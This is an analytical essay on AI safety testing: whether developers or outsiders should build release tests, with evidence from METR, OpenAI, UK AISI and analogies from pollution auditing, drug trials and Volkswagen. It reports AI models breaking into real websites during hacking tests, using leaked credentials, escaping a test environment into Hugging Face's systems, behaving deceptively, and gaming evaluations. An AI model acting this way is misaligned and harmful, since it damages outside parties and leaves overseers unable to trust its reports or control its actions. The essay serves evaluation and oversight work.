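Reviewers can check a developer by running brief tests or by reading its whole argument. In October 2026 three METR researchers took the second approach when they reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). This claim concerns misalignment, or what a model would choose to do, whereas a capability test concerns what it could do.

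METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument about misalignment therefore rests partly on capability tests. Anthropic's own case similarly starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If its testers had failed to draw out what the models can do, that would weaken both the misalignment argument and the conclusions about capability.

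The review was fairly light. The three researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but not whether the experiments behind it were sound. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

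The later study of automated research went much deeper, but readers can check less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern with this subject. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers who trust METR can learn a lot from this, but they can see only part of the reasoning behind its conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

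In May 2026, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Outside review can be useful in this way even when the reviewer runs no tests.

### What companies promise

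Anthropic let METR do this work, but a company can decline. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

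The researchers found independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers capability testing. Companies can copy governance practices from older industries, but nobody has long experience of testing AI models for catastrophic abilities.

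Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their practice, and a company may do more than it promises, or less. OpenAI paid for a good deal of outside testing of Astra's abilities in 2026, regardless of what its framework required. A framework's wording matters most when an outside test would be inconvenient. If the framework doesn't commit the company to letting outsiders repeat its dangerous-capability tests, the company can skip that step in a hurried release without violating the framework.

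The frameworks' low scores also depend on the standard used. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and a framework written in 2024 or 2025 could hardly match it. But the vagueness the study describes directly affects the tests. If a company has not defined an acceptable risk in advance, it can look at the test scores before deciding whether they are low enough.

### When developers find the danger themselves

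The best evidence in favour of in-house testing is that it sometimes produces results the company would rather not have. In June 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical in cybersecurity, because it could find flaws and pieces of attacks but failed to carry out complete attacks on its own. OpenAI could not make that kind of argument about Astra. After only a few days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability.

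Astra might have seen the flaws in ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, as described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

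Acting when danger cannot be ruled out is a good rule for tests in which a model's failure proves little. If developers waited for proof of danger, weak elicitation would always favour release. OpenAI applied this rule in August and responded to doubt with more testing and stricter controls.

A finding of Critical does not necessarily prevent a release, though. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the announcement, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. The finding delayed the release by several weeks and led to some extra safeguards. Once a company admits that a model is dangerous, its case for release depends on the safeguards, and the company usually designs the tests of those safeguards too. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, up from 59% for Sol. That score is less informative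 if the attempts were weak or resembled those used in training.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the newspaper, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's own tests stopped the release, but they measured conduct, so the case is better evidence of the company's willingness to act on a bad result than of its ability to find hidden skills. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which limited the commercial loss.

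Anthropic has published bad news about itself too. In its August report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights another disclosure in the same report. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026. Publishing this was to the company's credit, but the disclosure came only after a safeguard that Anthropic had designed and was responsible for checking had failed to cover these conversations for eleven months.

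These cases are some evidence that developers don't simply hide bad results, but they don't show how many other bad results stayed private. The Critical rating and the decision to shelve a model both went against OpenAI's short-term interests, which is a reason to give some credit to its less dramatic findings.

How much credit a laboratory's own results deserve depends on the kind of test. Astra showed its hacking ability by breaking into a browser, and anyone watching could see that the attack had worked. An honest and reasonably competent laboratory will usually notice such a success. The conclusion about Astra's biological capabilities rests on low scores in four prediction tasks, and an equally honest laboratory could get those scores because it chose the wrong tasks or failed to elicit the model's best performance.

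## The argument for separating test construction from model development

One proposed remedy for badly chosen tests is to have somebody other than the developer write them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Builders with a stake in a system's passing tend to build tests that are easier to pass.
2. Outsiders cannot see this from the published result, or correct for it.
3. Other builders would have less of the same bias, and different coverage gaps.
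4. The gain from using other builders exceeds the loss in knowledge, access, speed and security.

Conclusion: whoever develops a model should not build the tests that decide its release.

A developer wants a low score on a test of a dangerous skill, so a test that is "easier to pass" may have harder tasks or use less elicitation. Few people have compared developers' and outsiders' tests of the same AI model, so most of the evidence for the first premise comes from other industries. Having someone else build the test also doesn't reduce a company's influence over how people run it or report its result.

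### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

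Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
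- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these re-checks earned more.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors of these factories reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

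The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. Factories under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most.

This is strong evidence that incentives affect how people run and report tests, but it doesn't show how incentives affect test construction. The state decided what to measure, and auditors used the same procedures under both systems. The reform also left one weakness in the design, since auditors still arranged their visits in advance and a factory could turn on its filters for the day.

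The experiment also shows that using outsiders is not enough. Gujarat's auditors already worked for separate firms, but the factories chose and paid them. An AI evaluator in the same position would have a similar reason to please its client. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change helped. The researchers expect the changes to depend on one another. Without re-checks, for instance, a factory could still bribe an auditor paid by the central fund.

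The effect in AI would probably be smaller, since well-known AI evaluators have more to lose from inventing results than auditors did in a market where almost nobody trusted their reports. Re-checking results is also harder in AI. SecureBio could repeat OpenAI's virology test and get a similar score, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is the way a meter measures smoke.

### Sponsored drug trials

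Medicine offers better evidence about building tests because drug companies design many of the trials of their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, reviewed 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked well and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often, so some of the bias came from the write-up.

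The review is much less informative about harmful side effects, the closest parallel to AI safety. Only four papers compared these, and their combined ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. This means sponsorship could have made favourable results on harm either more or less common.

The reviewers' list of ways a sponsor can influence a study includes the question, design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" (Medical Xpress, 2017). The review can't separate their effects or rule out that companies sponsor trials of drugs that really are better.

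*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with that problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's reported advantage over the other treatments was 49% larger when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

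Oostrom then looked for the cause. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients enrolled explained only about 4% of the effect, although the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%. Unpublished trials seem to explain far more. Using a public register, Oostrom estimated that about four trials took place for every one whose results were available. Adding the missing trials, with results assumed to resemble those of known unpublished trials, removed about 90% of the effect. A narrower assumption about how many trials were missing removed about half.

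These estimates are rough, but they count against the first premise. If companies create bias mostly by withholding results, requiring them to register and publish every trial would do more good than having someone else design the trials. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration, though other reporting practices were changing too.

However, the 49% figure leaves out the choice of what to compare the drug with, one of the most important decisions in designing a trial, because Oostrom looked only at trials of the same drugs. A separate analysis found that sponsors tended to choose weaker competitors for their products. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that builders with a stake in the result make tests easier to pass.

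AI developers probably have more freedom than drug companies to choose how their products are measured. Most antidepressant trials use the same scale to measure depression, but no standard scale exists for how much a model helps someone make a pathogen. OpenAI had to choose both the tasks and the thresholds when it assessed whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical in biology.

### Volkswagen and the published test

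Regulators wrote the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated on, so the fraud is weaker evidence for having outsiders write tests than it may appear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) describes how the company cheated. In the standard test, a car drives on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and turned the pollution controls up, then turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in America.

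Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the emissions test conditions were public so that an independent party could run the test openly and fairly. This also meant manufacturers knew exactly what to prepare for. After the diesel emissions scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory. Many of the manufacturers had not hidden their defeat devices and said the devices were legal.

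The Volkswagen case is therefore evidence that companies fit products to tests, but it doesn't support the premise that they build easy tests. It does give AI evaluators a reason to keep test content from developers and to change it often. The parallel is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, while a language model may learn to recognise them without its developer intending it.

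The discovery of the fraud supports the third premise, that a different builder can close a coverage gap. In March 2014, West Virginia University published a study, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, that measured emissions on the road. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the software, but a test with a different design revealed the discrepancy. Volkswagen then misled regulators about the cause for another 18 months, so even a good outside test didn't settle the matter by itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the agency announced in September 2015 that it would start screening for defeat devices.

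Contag and colleagues instead examined the engine software directly and found potential cheating code in 406 of 926 versions. Outside AI evaluators with access to a model's internal workings might similarly detect behaviour that its answers don't reveal, although nobody can yet read a language model as reliably as engine software.

### Whether readers can correct for the bias

If readers knew how much easier developers made their tests, they could discount the results accordingly. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors do this with industry-funded trials. But developers' AI safety tests vary in quality, and readers can't tell from a published score which tests are good.

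Suppose half of all developers build tests with a 10% coverage gap and half build tests with a 70% gap. Under the earlier assumptions, an unsafe system passes the better test 19% of the time and the worse one 73% of the time, an average of 46%. A reader who can't tell the tests apart and starts out 50% confident that a system is safe should become 68% confident after any pass. That is right on average, but a reader who could tell them apart should be 84% confident after a pass on the better test and 58% confident after a pass on the worse one. Careful developers therefore get no credit for their extra work and have less reason to do it.

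Such differences are hard to spot in medicine. Cochrane's reviewers found that sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). The reviewers therefore could not use these checks to explain why the sponsored studies had more favourable results.

Publishing every task would help readers look for gaps, but it would also let models train on the tasks. A developer could instead let an outsider inspect the test in private. The second premise is therefore true of published results but not of everything a developer could show an outsider. Private inspection might cost less than having someone else build the test. It would probably be better at finding bad tasks than missing ones, because an inspector who starts from the developer's list may overlook the same threats the developer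 did.

### Crash ratings that manufacturers design for

The European organisation Euro NCAP gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars. It writes its own test protocols, and manufacturers know what they contain. The ratings are still useful. In real crashes, people in five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than people in two-star cars. A manufacturer that strengthens a car to do well in a crash test usually makes it safer in other crashes too.

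Tests of automatic braking and steering are easier to prepare for in ways that don't help on the road. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* warns that a system tuned to narrow test conditions may score well but do worse after small, realistic changes. Palao, a Euro NCAP official, told Auto Express that "there is a formula to get five stars" and that some manufacturers had tuned systems this way, while others consistently designed for real traffic.

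Euro NCAP responded by varying its tests from 2026 onward. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists variations including speed, the car's starting position, surrounding clutter, obstructed views and glare. Euro NCAP also assesses driver assistance on real roads and plans to update its protocols every three years. Smy reports that its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, said more flexible tests would stop manufacturers from engineering cars to a narrow set of targets.

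The AI equivalent would be to change the tools, the file layout or the order of events in a task, so that a model could not succeed by learning one version. But a three-year cycle would be far too slow, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

Euro NCAP's experience only partly supports the third premise. Manufacturers didn't write the protocol, but it still had a gap, partly because Euro NCAP itself needed to keep tests narrow to control costs and compare cars fairly. Outside AI evaluators have the same reasons to keep tests narrow, and they can also repeat a developer's mistakes, as the flaws in Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro showed.

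Better evidence for the premise comes from AI itself. SecureBio's protein-design task revealed progress in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's gene-therapy test had not. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives two reasons to expect such differences. An evaluator without a conflict of interest can choose which risks to test, and a government evaluator can draw on national-security expertise that companies lack.

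Outsiders may have the opposite bias. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI may be tempted to build tests that make models look dangerous, which could delay useful products. This bias is more likely to be discovered than one that makes models look safe, because a developer whose model fails has a strong reason to look for faults in the test.

### What developers know

Developers know what a model was trained on, which prompts suit it and where earlier versions failed. UK AISI wrote in its early days that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a determined attacker could. Testing that draws out too little can miss a dangerous ability, which is the error that separation is meant to prevent.

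An unbiased outsider could therefore make the evidence worse. Suppose the developer's test has a 40% gap, and an outsider's has a 60% gap because the outsider gets less out of the model. If the outsider's test replaces the developer's, a pass raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 61% instead of 68%.

Most of this knowledge concerns elicitation, however, and the people who improve a model's performance don't have to write the test tasks. The developer's engineers could tune the harness on practice tasks while the outsider keeps the test tasks secret. UK AISI already uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing. The outsider can also use its own harness, in case the engineers don't try hard to find dangerous skills.

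Knowledge of the training data is harder to share. Someone needs to check whether the outside builder's tasks closely resemble tasks the model was trained on. The developer can't do this without seeing the test, and the outside builder can't do it without access to some of the developer's most valuable data. An outside builder may therefore have to accept more uncertainty about contamination than the developer would.

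### Testing during development and before a deadline

The argument for separation covers only the tests that decide release. Developers would still build the tests they use during training, when they need to test many versions of a model and it would be impractical to send each one to an outside builder. These early tests are worth keeping. In August 2026, OpenAI's own early tests gave it several weeks to strengthen its safeguards before it released GPT-6 Astra.

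But a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it, for instance while employees use it or during a test. Tests at the point of release come too late to prevent that. Outsiders could also build the tests used to decide when a company may start using a model internally, but they would have to do much more work, at earlier and less predictable times.

Outside tests can also delay a release. UK AISI describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. More careful tests take one to two weeks, and the most thorough can take several weeks, which is a large part of the 11 weeks between OpenAI's two releases.

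Test builders can write most of a test before the model exists, so the developer has to wait only while they adapt and run it. UK AISI also plans to save time by using slower tests only when faster ones find something worrying. This works if the fast tests seldom miss a dangerous skill, which the institute treats as an open question. If they miss too much, someone has to choose between a longer delay and weaker evidence, and a developer that sets the deadline makes that choice for everyone else.

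### Secrets and the Irregular incident

Outside testing gives more people access to unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off, and to details of possible attacks, and any of them could leak something. For some threats, though, governments hold the most sensitive information. UK AISI notes that working out how an attack might happen often requires secret knowledge about the people who might attempt it. A developer that writes such a test alone lacks this knowledge.

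Secrecy makes tests harder to correct, whoever builds them. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because it had the tasks. If a government writes a secret test and a model fails, the developer may be unable to tell whether the test was faulty. A second outside body could review the tasks, but then more people would see them.

An incident in July 2026 revealed a different risk. Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra, was giving OpenAI models hacking challenges in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular had mistakenly configured the environment to allow it. OpenAI (2026) reports that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real website through a basic security flaw, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, then found and used login details for the site.

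Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and began repairs. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the website's own data, but the investigation was still under way.

This is direct evidence that specialist outsiders do not always build safe test environments. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. If a few outside firms build tests for the whole industry, one firm's mistake can affect several companies' models, whereas an error in one developer's private environment would usually affect only its own.

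In the UK AISI tests that led Claude Mythos 5 to attack a real software project, two of the 19 events the institute identified involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup didn't work. UK AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet to make the test more realistic, whereas Irregular had connected its models by accident. The institute had not clearly told the models what they could do online, which it named as a possible cause of the events.

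These incidents are not a strong argument for in-house tests, because in the same month models escaped from a hacking test that OpenAI was running itself. The cases are too few to show whether developers or outside testers run safer tests. OpenAI concluded that outside testing should continue, with better rules for isolation, login details, monitoring and when to stop a test.

The people who write a hacking task also don't have to run the network it uses. A specialist facility could host tasks from many builders, though it would need strong checks to keep one mistake from affecting all of them. One simple precaution is to give fictional targets names with endings such as ".test", which the internet's naming system reserves so that they can't belong to a real website. That would have prevented the mix-up over the name, but the models would still have had internet access.

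### Keeping in-house tests but denying them the final word

The four premises compare outside tests with the developer's, but a regulator or company can use both. Ignoring the developer's test would waste evidence, because passes on two tests with different gaps support a safety claim better than a pass on either one alone.

A better rule is that a bad result on either test can stop a release, but a good result on the developer's test alone can't permit one. Bad news from a developer is more credible than good news, so the rule gives it more weight. The drawback is that more safe models will be held back. If each test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, and these errors are independent, the two together will hold back 19%, at least until someone investigates.

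The rule could also discourage developers from looking for danger. If passing an in-house test is no longer enough for release but failing one can still prevent it, a developer has less to gain from testing thoroughly, especially for a skill with little commercial value, such as pathogen design. The rule therefore needs a minimum standard for in-house tests, and some penalty when an outsider easily finds a danger the developer should have caught.

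Outsiders could save effort by checking the developer's results. Euro NCAP now does something like this with its new variations, for which a test laboratory verifies the performance that the manufacturer claims. Suppose an AI developer reports results for 100 tasks, ten of them false, and an outsider repeats 20 tasks at random. Those 20 have about a 90% chance of including at least one false result. This is a good way to catch misreporting, which was the main problem in Gujarat. But repeating the developer's tasks can't reveal a danger that none of them covers, so the outsider also needs its own tasks.

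UK AISI has warned that the science is too young for outside evaluators to certify that a model is safe. The rule lets evaluators delay a release when they find a problem, but it does not require them to certify safety, and passing their test remains limited evidence that a model is safe.

### The argument that remains

The evidence doesn't support banning developers from building release tests. Drug companies choose favourable comparisons, but much of the bias in their trials seems to come from unpublished results. The Gujarat case shows that an outside tester can be badly biased if the company being tested picks and pays it. The Volkswagen and Euro NCAP cases show that companies can prepare for a test they didn't write.

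A narrower argument for separation still holds. Even an impartial developer can overlook a route to harm, and readers can't tell from its published scores how much it has missed. A builder with different methods will probably miss different things, and one that the developer neither chooses nor pays has less reason to make the test easy. So a developer's own tests should not be enough to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it scored low on dangerous skills or behaved well in tests. At least one test that can stop the release should come from a builder that meets both conditions, and the developer should not see the test's tasks beforehand. The developer should still help with elicitation and run its own tests, which can also stop the release.

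This argument is strongest for severe dangers that would be hard to notice or reverse after release. Several weeks of outside testing may not be worthwhile for a minor fault that users would quickly report and the developer could easily fix.

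## Ways to separate the two, and what each leaves with the developer

A developer can hand some of the seven decisions in a test to outsiders and keep the rest. Developers, governments and researchers have tried or proposed several ways of doing this. The table shows who usually makes each decision, though terms differ between agreements.

| Arrangement | Harm and tasks | Tools, surroundings and elicitation | Scoring and choice of runs | Conclusion |
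|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house tests with outside review | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, with the reviewer's comments |
| Outside running of agreed tests | Developer, or both | Outsider | Outsider | Developer |
| Held-out tests built by others | Outsider | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | Developer |
| Joint construction | Both | Both | Both, or developer | Developer |
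| Government institute | Institute | Institute, with the developer's help | Institute | Institute advises |
| Embedded evaluators | Both, within an agreed scope | Evaluator, within the access granted | Evaluator, subject to redaction | Evaluator reports |
| Licensed verifier or insurer | Verifier or insurer | Verifier or insurer | Verifier or insurer | Verifier certifies, or insurer sets a price |

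Unless a law makes a certificate or an insurance policy a condition of release, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

### Reviewing, running and writing the tests

The smallest change is to let outsiders inspect tests that the developer builds and runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December 2026, of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will read selected tests, many transcripts from past runs, and safety case documents. This makes it harder for OpenAI to leave out bad runs or misdescribe what a test measures. But OpenAI decides which tests Transluce sees and can refuse requests for more. Transluce may also run some of its own tests on the models, which could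 reveal problems that OpenAI's tests miss.

A developer can instead agree on the tasks with an outsider, who then runs and scores them. UK AISI did something like this with GPT-5.5 when it attacked the model's safeguards using malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Having an outsider run the tasks stops the developer from picking the best run, and it guards against weak elicitation if the outsider uses its own harness. It doesn't test for harms that the agreed tasks leave out, however often the outsider repeats the tasks.

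With a held-out test, someone else also chooses the tasks, and the developer can't train on them because it never sees them. Epoch AI's 50 reserved FrontierMath problems are a small example. The developer may still choose which outside tests to use, and if it chooses after seeing the scores, it can discard tests whose results it dislikes. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, suggest that governments, foundations or AI companies could fund outside test builders through grants. They expect this to encourage experiments and replication but warn that funders would have less control over quality.

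Joint construction combines the developer's knowledge of its model with an outsider's knowledge of the danger. OpenAI built one of its biology tests this way with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. But the developer has seen the tasks, and the two sides may settle on the same mistaken idea of what a dangerous model looks like. They could reduce the first problem by designing a practice version together and having the outsider write the final test alone. The final test would need a different design, because a model can learn both a test's template and its individual answers.

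A government institute such as UK AISI can choose the harm, write the tasks and run the test without money from the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues think this is most useful when a test requires secret information, or when companies and private evaluators both have reasons to go easy on a model. They warn that it is expensive and does little to help other test builders develop, so they also suggest that institutes hire private experts to work with them. They caution against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological tests doesn't require one.

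A government institute has no commercial reason to pass a model, but it may have political ones if its government is trying to attract AI companies. It also usually needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can examine what tests of a finished model would not reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring catches a misbehaving agent. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

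*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

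In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The developer does not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
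- **Variety.** Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
- **Protection.** The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
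- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories run organisations, including Transluce, that do this work, so they stand to gain from more of it. But the conditions on money and editorial control address a real problem, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed.

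OpenAI's pilot fell short of the access condition. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. This blanket restriction on publication seems hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on openness.

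Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

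NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access to those messages matters because an engineer is more likely to express doubts about a test to a colleague than in an official document. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

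Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot doesn't fulfil the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations. Both points are fair, because the assessors have less access than Altman promised but more than outside testers usually get.

The pilot also shows which decisions an embedded evaluator can take over. OpenAI proposed its largest reinforcement learning run so far as METR's focus. METR will look for misconduct in that run, setting its own priorities and designing its own elicitation experiments. Apollo will assess four claims, including one that training did not encourage models to work against their developers' oversight.

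Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. This gives both sides a clear question to answer. But a developer that writes the claims also chooses which harms to examine, so it keeps the first of the seven decisions. Evaluators could guard against this by adding claims of their own.

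OpenAI also influences that decision by saying what it wants assessed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company published four priority areas and seven principles for assessors, including a principle that they allow time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a test was badly designed.

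Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. Evaluators may have permission to read records but not enough time to read them all. Suppose a company opens a million transcripts to five evaluators, who each read 200 a day for 30 days. They will read 3% of them. If ten of the transcripts reveal a serious fault and the evaluators choose at random, they have a 26% chance of reading at least one of those ten. A good search tool would improve those odds, but one built by the developer might miss the same things as the developer's own monitoring.

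### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Some legislators want to license private organisations to check AI developers. Under these proposals, the state would set safety outcomes, and licensed verifiers would compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that verifiers are closer to the technology than a government agency and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, so competition could favour the most lenient. Connecticut, for instance, has passed a law letting its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme. A developer that could quietly try all five and show only a favourable verdict would have the same kind of advantage as one that publishes only its best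 run. One safeguard would be to make verifiers tell the state each time they refuse verification.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests a related arrangement. The body that licenses verifiers would receive their full findings, so the developer could not hide a bad result from it. After the developer fixed a fault, the verifier would retest the system and check that the fix had not caused new problems. The developer would also receive the full report and record. If these included the test tasks, the verifier would need new ones for the retest.

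Licensing verifiers doesn't by itself make them responsible for building the tests. A state could require them to write their own tasks, but a weaker law might let them certify a developer after reading its paperwork and in-house results.

The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to commission good tests, look for harms that the developer's own tests leave out, and charge more when the results are worrying. This corrects the incentive to be lenient more directly than a code of conduct would.

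As with liability in general, the incentive is weaker for disasters larger than the policy covers. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. A better test would cost $5 million and halve the risk. It would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

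### Access, secrecy and time

Whoever builds a test can only measure what the developer's access terms allow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three levels:

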